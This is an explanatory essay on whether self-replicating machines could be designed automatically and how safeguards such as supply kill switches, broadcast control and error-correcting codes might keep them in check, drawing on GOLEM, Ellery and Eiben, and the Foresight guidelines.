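Companies would like to automate engineering. If machines could design other machines, building a replicator might become much easier, because part of the difficulty is knowing what to build. The rest of the difficulty is physical construction. A full set of drawings for NASA's lunar factory would save its builders years of work, but they would still need a furnace, a chip plant and a rocket.

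Design is part of the first-copy cost, so a builder pays for it once. Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, gave the example in HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000) of a robot that vacuums a house without falling down the stairs. It could cost millions to develop and sell for $5,000, when a customer could hire someone with a $100 vacuum cleaner. If development costs $5 million, a company that sells a million robots has to recover $5 from each, while one that sells 1,000 has to recover $5,000. Automated design therefore makes the most difference to machines that few people want, such as a runaway replicator.

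### The GOLEM experiment

In 2000 Pollack and Hod Lipson, who built the cube robots five years later, tried to automate the design and manufacture of a robot (*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*). They gave a computer program called GOLEM three kinds of building block. Bars connected by ball joints formed the body. Actuators made some of the bars longer or shorter. Artificial neurons, simple units that send signals to one another, controlled the actuators. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but could not react to anything.

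The program started with 200 robots that had no parts. It repeatedly picked a robot, made a copy with at least one random change, and replaced another robot with the copy. A change might lengthen a bar, split it in two, add a neuron or connect a neuron to a bar. The program then simulated the new robot for 12 cycles of its neural network and measured how far its centre of mass had moved. Robots that moved further were more likely to be copied.

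No robot moved for the first few dozen generations, because a robot can't move without an actuator connected to a changing signal. Each run simulated about 100,000 robots over 300 to 600 generations. The successful designs typically had around 20 building blocks. The program did not reward symmetry, but some of these designs were symmetrical, perhaps because symmetrical robots are more likely to travel in a straight line.

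Simple robots also had an unintended advantage. The score depended only on distance, but when Lipson and Pollack ran the program on several processors at once, simple robots reproduced more quickly because their simulations finished sooner.

A second program turned some of the winners into solid models, using ready-made designs for a bar, a joint and an actuator. A commercial 3D printer then made each body in one piece, with the balls already inside their sockets. Printing took 12 to 22 hours. People snapped in standard motors, and a microcontroller ran the neural network that had evolved with the body.

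Lipson and Pollack built three robots. The table shows how far each one travelled. The distances for the real robots are adjusted because the printed bodies were smaller than the simulated ones.

| Robot | In simulation | In reality | Share of simulated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | Almost 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

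The robot that went furthest in simulation travelled almost three-quarters less far in reality. The best performer in reality was the robot that had done worst of the three in simulation. All three moved as the simulation predicted, but the limbs of the arrow and the pusher slipped because the simulated friction was unrealistic.

Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one, because a program that searches 100,000 designs for the highest score will tend to find designs that benefit from errors in the simulator. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real performance the *reality gap*.

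### The reply to Joy

The GOLEM results appeared about five months after Joy's essay, which Lipson and Pollack cited. They wrote that their evolutionary program, the conversion to solid models and the printer together formed "a primitive replicating robot", but that there were "many, many further steps before this technology could become dangerous". Traubman's *The natural selection of robotics*, a report for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, says they also called Joy's scenario very far from reality. Joy was not reassured. Hayadan's *Scientists have succeeded in developing a robot that makes robots* reports, in translation, that he told the New York Times we should not do some of the things we probably can do.

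The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote a commentary for *Nature*. A Washington Post report, reposted online by Molloy (2000) in *System Creates 'Robotic Life'--Automatically*, quotes him as calling the work "a long-awaited and necessary step toward the ultimate dream of self-evolving machines". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* ends the quotation with "self-reproducing machines", which would be a different achievement. GOLEM evolved designs, but none of its robots could make another robot.

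Freitas and Merkle therefore did not count GOLEM as self-replication. The printed robots could do much less than the system that produced them, and they needed human assembly and a printer. The printer cost $50,000, which was cheap at the time. Lipson and Pollack acknowledged that a printer that could print another printer was still a long way off.

Their reply to Joy was therefore right about GOLEM. It is less informative about later machines, because a process with many steps can still be quick if computers can do most of them. Since 2000, automated design has advanced much faster than automated fabrication.

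### Design in seconds, then a workshop

The GOLEM program took several days to find its designs. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023) reports a method that designed a robot in less than 30 seconds on a laptop. It needed ten design attempts, compared with about 100,000 for GOLEM, though each attempt takes more calculation than one of GOLEM's random changes.

The program is fast because it uses *gradient descent* instead of trial and error. The simulator calculates how small changes to each part of the body would affect performance, and the program then changes all the parts in the directions that improve it. Earlier researchers had used this approach to design virtual robots but had not built them.

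Fast design does not remove the reality gap. *Computational Design and Fabrication of Modular Robots with Untethered Control* (2025) describes a program that designed three "frog-bots", one for walking on flat ground, one for climbing a slope and one for swimming. All three were built, but people had to adjust their movements by hand to make them work well.

Researchers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by making the simulation less predictable. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) trains one controller to work with many four-legged bodies, then uses it to compare them. During training, the simulator gives the robots random pushes, adds noise to their observations and varies their physical properties, so the controller can't rely on one exact version of the simulation. But the researchers chose how much to vary these properties by testing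 real robots. A designer working on a new kind of machine would not have those measurements.

Brodbeck and colleagues skipped the simulation and had their "mother robot" build and test every design. This avoids the reality gap but limits the search. Each experiment tried 100 robots, about a thousandth of the number in a GOLEM run. They identified time as a particular constraint, since a simulation can test thousands or millions of designs relatively quickly.

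With so few trials, it is important to choose carefully which designs to test. Rosendo, von Atzigen and Iida (2017), in *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots*, combined a robot that builds and tests child robots with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to estimate which untested designs are most promising. A robot can also run many physical trials if the product is simple enough. In *Robotic automation and unsupervised cluster assisted modeling*, a robot made and threw more than 500 paper aeroplanes, classified their flights and used the results to design others, all without human input. Paper aeroplanes are an unusually easy case because the raw material costs almost nothing and there are no parts to assemble.

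Lipson and Pollack wrote that the evolutionary process must eventually accept feedback from the robots it produced. *RoboBuilder* (2026) takes up this idea with AI agents that design a robot's body and controller together and get feedback from videos of real robots. Earlier programs use language models to evolve robot bodies or debate competing designs, and one works from a description in words. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, also cites work in which a language model replaces natural selection in designing soft robots. Tools like these could let someone ask for a robot without knowing how to design one.

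The machines in these projects crawl, walk, climb, swim or fly, but they do not make anything. A program can score a crawler by simulating a few seconds of movement. To score a replicator, it would have to simulate the machine making a copy of itself, then check that the copy could make another. Progress with crawlers is therefore weak evidence about how soon a program could design a replicator.

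Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. The Robohub talk *robot bodies and how to evolve them* explains part of the reason. One way to evolve real robots is to build an "evofactory", which needs a lot of automated equipment. The alternative is for robots to reproduce without a factory, as animals do. This was one aim of the Symbrion project, which had only limited success.

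Fabrication has also advanced more slowly than some people expected. In 2000 Lipson told Haaretz that printers might eventually make a robot's circuits and motor as well as its body. That December Joseph Jacobson of MIT predicted that his group would print a very simple processor within 12 to 18 months. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the group had printed working transistors and small motors by 2002. But in 2021 Eiben and colleagues wrote that no 3D printer could yet produce a complete working robot. By then, people or robot arms had been adding the motors for more than two decades.

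### What an AI engineer could do

Designing a body is only a small part of engineering a replicator. Somebody also has to work out how to make every component, in what order and with which tools. GOLEM largely avoided this problem because its printer could make almost any shape the program produced.

Much of this planning is desk work, which suits AI. Drawing up the lunar factory's missing parts list, for example, would have taken tens of thousands of working hours. An engineer working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to complete 20,000 hours of work. If 1,000 AI agents could each work at the same speed and divide the job perfectly, they would finish in 20 hours. In practice they could not divide it perfectly, because changing one part affects others, but the work could still go much faster. The result might be a design for a replicator or a long list of parts that the factory could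 not make.

AI could also help people with little training to build a machine. It could explain each step, look at photographs of the work and suggest why something had failed. If assembling a machine takes 200 steps and a beginner does each one correctly 99% of the time, the beginner will complete about 13% of the machines without a mistake. If an AI adviser catches nine out of ten mistakes, the figure rises to about 82%.

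This calculation shows how valuable such advice could be, but not how good it is. An adviser can catch only the mistakes it has some way to detect, and a correct explanation does not give a beginner manual skill. A system might also answer engineering questions well but be much worse at helping someone in a workshop. Researchers could test this by comparing how well people build real machines with and without the system. Its success at designing simulated robots is only weak evidence of how much it would help them.

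Advice also helps more with some machines than with others. Someone assembling a printer from a kit mainly needs instructions, but someone making a motor from ore also needs a furnace, a wire-drawing machine and magnets.

### Could a machine make its successor cheaper?

The strongest argument for worrying about self-design is that it might make machines cheaper to build as well as to design. A machine could design a successor with fewer parts, looser tolerances or cheaper materials, and that successor could do the same for the next machine. High fabrication costs would then protect people only until repeated redesign had eliminated those costs.

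Lipson and Pollack hoped that their technology might someday lead to a "bootstrap" in which robots design and build more complex robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes their comparison with the way a forge, a mill and a lathe "lead to more mills and lathes", and eventually to the industrial revolution. Pollack, Hornby and colleagues (2003) also emphasised in *Computer Creativity in the Automatic Design of Robots* that automatic design could be cheap.

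Suppose a machine costs *c*₀ to copy, of which *v* goes on parts that it has to buy. If each redesign removes a fraction *s* of the remaining cost, then after *k* redesigns a copy costs

*c*ₖ = *v* + (*c*₀ − *v*)(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a $20,000 robot contains $1,000 of chips and each redesign cuts its other costs by a fifth, a copy costs about $3,040 after ten redesigns. If each redesign takes 20 prototypes, they cost $324,000 for the first redesign but only about $61,000 for the tenth, because the machine is cheaper by then. The prototypes for all ten redesigns cost about $1.6 million. The redesigns save nearly $17,000 on every later copy, so they pay for themselves in fewer than 100 copies.

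An owner with a few hundred robots would therefore want these redesigns for ordinary commercial reasons. Human engineers already do this kind of work, so self-design is not a completely new danger. But it could speed up the redesigns and make them affordable for owners who could not pay a team of engineers.

Redesign might even remove the cost of the chips, by replacing them with something the machine can make. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an extreme version that Chris Phoenix sketched in 1998. His machine would occupy a few cubic feet and have about 2,000 parts. Two hydraulic arms would cut the parts from soft plastic, harden them with ultraviolet light and assemble them. Its computer would use fluid moving through plastic channels instead of electric current in a chip. The computer would have one kilobyte of memory and read its instructions from about 400 metres of punched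 tape.

Nobody knows whether Phoenix's machine would work. His sketch did not settle the materials, the assembly procedures, the error rate or whether the machine could cut its parts accurately enough. But it shows why a replicator may not need the parts that today's machines can't make. For example, it can use a slow, bulky computer if that is good enough to control the copying.

Fast design could also weaken bottlenecks more simply, by fitting each machine to the parts available. The GOLEM program designed robots around a list of available parts. A later program might design a different body for each set of motors on hand. A supplier who refused to sell one model of motor would then have much less power to stop the copying. Scrap would also become more useful, provided the machine could find out what each salvaged part could do.

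### Where design runs into the workshop

Faster design speeds up development only until building and testing take up most of the time. If a robot like GOLEM's takes three days to design and 18 hours to print, cutting the design time to 30 seconds makes the whole process about five times as fast. Even instantaneous design would hardly improve on that, because printing already takes up nearly all the remaining time.

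A full test of a replicator takes at least as long as making one copy. If copying takes a year, as the NASA team assumed for its lunar factory, testing ten designs in succession takes at least ten years, however quickly a computer produces them. The minimum falls to ten days if copying takes a day. Builders can test many designs at the same time if they can afford enough machines, but any design that relies on the result of an earlier test has to wait for that test to finish.

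The cost of testing depends on how reliable the machine must be and how much each copy costs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one copy in 1,000 fails, a builder needs about 3,000 successful copies in a row. That costs $300,000 at $100 a copy, but $60 million at $20,000 a copy. Cheap fabrication therefore lowers the cost of learning to build a better machine, which could in turn make fabrication cheaper.

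This protects people less from a careless builder than from a company with customers, because a dangerous replicator needs only a reproduction number above one. A builder could often tell after a few dozen trials whether a design was close to that.

Measurement may be a harder problem than testing time. The GOLEM robots slipped because their simulator had the wrong friction. More computing inside that simulator could not have corrected the mistake, so someone had to watch a real robot move. At the time, the roboticist Maja Mataric told HPCwire that it was not at all clear how to design and manufacture sensors in the same automated way. A machine that makes its own successor needs sensors to check the result, and instruments accurate enough for the parts it is making. A video can show that a leg drags on the floor, but not that a bearing is a thousandth of a millimetre out of shape.

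A program can specify an accurate bearing as quickly as it can specify a wooden block, but the bearing is still much harder to make. AI can help design better tools for making bearings, but each improved tool still has to be built in a workshop, which is slow. A self-designing machine could avoid this work by ordering its bearings and chips, but it would then depend on suppliers again.

Better design tools matter less for a robot that needs bought parts for every copy than for a free-range replicator, which nobody yet knows how to design.

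## Can the barriers to replication be kept in place deliberately?

Better design tools may remove some of the difficulties that now stop machines from copying themselves, but designers can add others. They can make a machine depend on something that only its owners can supply, or make it check its design for errors before making each copy.

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, apply this idea to a replicator that would build copies of itself on the Moon from local materials. Work on the machine has gone as far as 3D-printing most of an electric motor. Its designers have yet to print a vacuum tube, the old-fashioned component that it would use instead of chips. They propose six layers of protection, modelled on the way the Royal Navy defends its ships against aircraft:

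1. People build all the replicators in central factories.
2. People on Earth control the supply of salt.
3. People on the Moon control the supply of certain metals.
4. The machines' control circuits cannot learn.
5. The machines can receive messages but cannot send them to one another.
6. Error-correcting codes repair changes to the design before a copy inherits them.

### One factory that people can close

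If people build every machine in one factory, they can stop production by closing it. EvoSphere, Eiben's plan for evolving real robots, keeps this safeguard. The robots' designs can combine freely, but only one "birth clinic" can turn a design into a robot. New robots learn to use their bodies in a nursery, and only those that do their job well can have offspring. If the operators dislike what is evolving, they can close the clinic. This stops a dangerous population from growing, but the robots already built keep working.

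Without a clinic, population size is much harder to control. A program that evolves virtual creatures can fix their number, but Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) point out in *Evolution of Things* that real robots or bacteria that reproduce by themselves might die out or multiply explosively, and that preventing both could be difficult.

A central factory gives up the main reason for building replicators, which is their exponential growth. Each lunar machine would make two copies per generation and keep working, so the population would triple each time. After 13 generations, one machine would have become 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. (Ellery and Eiben get about two million because their formula adds up the populations of all the generations.) A factory that made 1,000 machines a year would need 1,600 years to match that. Ellery and Eiben therefore reject full centralisation as impractical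 and rely mainly on the salt, the metals and the codes.

### An ingredient that people can withhold

Salt is scarce on the Moon. The lunar machines would use it to make several chemicals, including hydrochloric acid, which breaks down rock. Without salt from Earth, they could not make silicone plastics, clear glass or some of the magnets they need for motors. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which people would mine from asteroid remains near the lunar south pole. Without those, the machines could not make tool steel, other magnets or vacuum tubes.

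Withholding either supply should stop the copying, so each acts as a kill switch. If each switch failed one time in 100, and for unrelated reasons, both would fail one time in 10,000. They would fail together much more often if one company ran both, so it helps that one is on Earth and the other on the Moon.

A kill switch that cuts off supplies acts slowly if the machines have reserves. The proposed chemistry recycles some of the salt, so a machine could keep working for a while after deliveries stopped. If every machine had stored enough salt and metal for ten copies, the population could still grow to 11 times its size. To limit this growth, suppliers would have to restrict each delivery to what the next copy needs and keep count of the copies.

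That makes the supply hubs a bottleneck, as Ellery and Eiben acknowledge. In the last of the 13 generations alone, the hubs would have to supply more than a million new machines. Opening more hubs would speed up the copying, but each one would need guarding. If the owners let the replicators build and run the hubs, the machines would control the supplies that the owners could otherwise cut off to stop them.

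An ingredient is also useless as a kill switch if the machines can get it elsewhere or do without it. Salt would not work on Earth, where the sea is full of it, or on Mars. In its 2000 guidelines for molecular machines, the Foresight Institute recommended making them depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in any natural environment. But von Neumann's universal constructor, a machine that can build anything it has a description of, might be able to make that too, which is a reason to avoid building one. A replicator does not need this universality, because it only has to be able to build itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests giving it up for a different reason, to keep replicators from evolving.

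Ordinary commercial pressure may lead people to find a substitute for salt. Salt would have to reach the Moon by rocket, so the owner of a lunar factory would want a process that used less of it or none. An engineer who eliminated the need for salt to save money would also disable the kill switch.

### Instructions from outside

Designers can also withhold information from the machines. In what *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the broadcast architecture, a central computer stores the plans and sends instructions to many simple machines. The book reports that Ralph Merkle, one of its authors, described machines that can barely interpret an instruction such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". Each machine carries out one step and waits for the next. It never holds the plans, so it could not build anything if it escaped.

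Living cells use a similar arrangement, in which the nucleus sends out chemical messages and up to ten million ribosomes follow them to make proteins. The broadcast architecture makes each machine simpler, since a copy needs no memory for plans and hardly any equipment for interpreting them. Unlike most safeguards, it could therefore make copying cheaper.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes exponential assembly, a design in which tiny robot arms on two surfaces build more arms, so that one becomes two, then four, then eight. The arms need ready-made parts, power and broadcast instructions from outside. They stop multiplying when the surfaces are full, or earlier if somebody cuts off any of these supplies.

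Machines that depend on an outside signal stop if it fails. By contrast, in Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, a network of automatic factories keeps using up the planet's resources after a war because the survivors have no way to tell it that the war is over.

Broadcasting gives control of the machines to whoever runs the transmitter. A thief might record a complete set of instructions and play it to a stolen machine. Encrypting the instructions, as the Foresight Institute recommended, would make this harder, especially if the owner kept changing the key. A fault could also make the central computer send every machine the wrong instructions at once, but a person could stop them all by switching off the transmitter.

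### Copies that cannot change

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a design so that a machine can find and repair mistakes. The simplest code stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 10¹⁷.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a burst of radiation could damage several copies at once. Extra copies also take up memory. The lunar replicator would store each bit in a separate magnetic ring, so five copies of a million-bit design would need five million rings. More efficient codes add check bits calculated from the data instead of repeating all of it. Ellery and Eiben suggest layering several codes and also keeping five copies of the design.

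They write that spacecraft communications typically have an error rate of one bit in a million, that space systems routinely achieve one in a billion, and that one in 10¹⁵ would be desirable for a population limited to a million machines. The table shows what these rates would mean if the design contained a million bits and machines copied it a million times.

| Chance of an error in each bit | Average errors per copy | Altered copies in a million |
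|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | About 630,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | About 1,000 |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 0.000000001 | Almost certainly none |

The earlier examples of how much evolution might cost assumed that one copy in 1,000 carries a change, which corresponds to one error in a billion bits. Reducing the error rate to one in 10¹⁵ bits would make changes a million times rarer. In the most favourable example, where each machine costs $100 and one change in 100 leaves a working machine, the expected cost of a working variant would rise from $10 million to $10 trillion.

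A machine can also check a design without repairing it. It calculates a short number, called a checksum, from the design and makes the copy only if that number matches a stored value. A random error would get past a 32-bit checksum only about once in four billion times. The Foresight Institute recommended going further and encrypting the design, so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint and make the altered machine useless instead of slightly different.

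Some replicators may be unable to evolve even without encryption. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments with Avida, a software world of self-copying programs, in which a program can reach a state where any mutation stops it from replicating. They suggest engineers might be able to build machines with the same property.

Codes protect only the written design, so they do not catch a crooked printer axis that a parent machine passes on to its copies, or behavior that a machine has learned. This is why the lunar replicator would have fixed control circuits. Its designers would train a network of artificial neurons in advance and build the trained network into the hardware. They have made a two-neuron version that steers a small desktop robot around obstacles.

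No two circuits come out exactly alike, so each needs fine adjustment. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary, because a circuit that can be adjusted might also be able to learn. People could adjust each circuit in a factory and then lock it. But a machine that builds its own copies would have to adjust their circuits itself, and a fault in the parent machine could affect the result. Preventing the machines from sending messages is also meant to limit them, by stopping them from combining their computing power.

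### How well the controls would work

These controls are most convincing as protection against accidents. A machine that strayed from the lunar base would have only its own reserves of salt and metals. A machine that relied on broadcasts would stop when it lost the signal. The more likely failure is that people could stop the machines but don't. If a program automatically sends salt to any machine that orders it, people may not notice that the population has grown too large. The owner may also hesitate, because cutting off the salt would halt the whole lunar industry.

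Evolution is harder to control because the checks are parts of the machine. If an error disables the checksum test in one machine, that machine still copies itself, but its descendants no longer catch later errors. If the test had taken 1% of the copying time, they would also multiply slightly faster.

The same could happen to a generation counter, another safeguard that Ellery and Eiben mention. Each copy would get a number one lower than its parent's, and a machine whose number had reached zero could not copy itself. The caps on the ends of chromosomes limit cell division similarly, by shortening as cells divide. If each machine could also make no more than two copies, the first machine and 13 generations of descendants would number at most 16,383. But a machine whose counter stuck would have more descendants than any other, and they might inherit the fault. Ellery and Eiben therefore want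 each machine to have several copies of functions like this one, with a vote between them.

Machines would be less likely to evolve a way around the need for salt, because one error might disable a counter but would not give a machine a new way to process rock. The most reliable safeguards therefore leave out an ability the machine would need to spread, instead of adding a check that could break.

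Ellery and Eiben concede that some evolution appears inevitable in a growing population. They also argue that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it gives an illusion of control. That claim seems too strong, since making inherited errors a million times rarer is an improvement. But the improvement would disappear if it made people confident enough to build a million times as many machines.

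### A builder who leaves the safeguards out

A builder who wants a machine to spread can leave out the counters and checksums. Someone starting with a safe machine could delete a checksum test in a moment, but would need much longer to design a chemical process that works without salt. Leaving abilities out of a machine therefore gives some protection against deliberate misuse too, though less as design tools improve.

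In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) accepts that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He suggests developing defences modelled on the immune system to detect and disable dangerous replicators, but warns that skilled attackers might turn such a system against itself, as in an autoimmune disease.

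People could instead try to find the builder before the machine is finished. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, worry more about deliberate abuse of advanced nanotechnology than about accidents. They think detecting weapons work would require watching small laboratories, with monitoring comparable to a surveillance state's. To limit the abuse of such powers, they propose a network of automatic monitors that would reveal nothing to people unless an agreed warning sign appeared, though they admit it would be difficult to build. A 100-tonne lunar-style factory would be much easier to find than a molecular machine.

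An honest builder may leave out safeguards too, because they slow copying. Suppose two companies each start with one machine that takes 30 days to copy itself, as does every copy. One company waits ten days for an approved shipment before each round of copying. After 360 days it has 512 machines, while its competitor has 4,096. If the machines are profitable, the slower company will be under strong pressure to drop the wait.

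Between states, the danger is that one will attack before the other is ready. Peterson and colleagues hope that rivals could design a shared defence system in advance and switch it on together. But each side would learn from those designs what the other might soon be able to build, which could tempt either to strike first. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to this problem.

### Rules and whom they bind

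The most detailed rules for physical replicators are the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Under these guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and developers should discourage evolution, keep records of all copying and give machines expiry dates. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they propose incentives to comply, such as insurance discounts for developers that do and restricted access to technology and markets for those that do not. The insurance idea developed from a suggestion by Bill Joy, who took part in a discussion of an earlier draft.

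In June 2000 the nanotechnology company Zyvex became the first corporate supporter of the guidelines, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Its support is weak evidence of wider acceptance, since Zyvex employed Freitas and Merkle, who had helped to write them. Jacobstein acknowledges that the guidelines were hard to get others to accept because they explicitly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation. His 2006 draft asks researchers, companies and governments to score their own compliance from 0 to 5.

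Voluntary rules can still influence people. Jacobstein cites the guidelines for research on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists combine from different sources), which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s. Privately funded researchers submitted their plans for review even though they did not have to. But voluntary review does not protect people from researchers who choose not to submit their plans.

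A 2003 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives called for a review of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards or guidelines. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the final law asked only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. Even the original bill would have required only a study, with no limits on builders.

The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference in California, are also voluntary. One of them calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. By contrast, institutions that break the US rule against funding work to create mirror organisms can lose federal money, but that rule covers living things, not machines.

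Phoenix and Drexler's proposed ban on building runaway replicators would need a law or treaty to bind anyone. The participants who drafted the Foresight guidelines did not agree to endorse a treaty. Jacobstein argues that a ban might put countries that obeyed it at a disadvantage, and that even if it were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% could still develop the technology.

This is a serious objection when a single replicator could cause a catastrophe, but such a ban could still greatly reduce the risk. Suppose, as before, that each person able to build a dangerous replicator has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in a given year. A ban that cut the number of such people from ten million to 1,000 would reduce the expected attempts from ten a year to one in 1,000 years. Attempts would probably be more frequent than that, because the people most determined to build a replicator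 would be the most likely to evade the ban.
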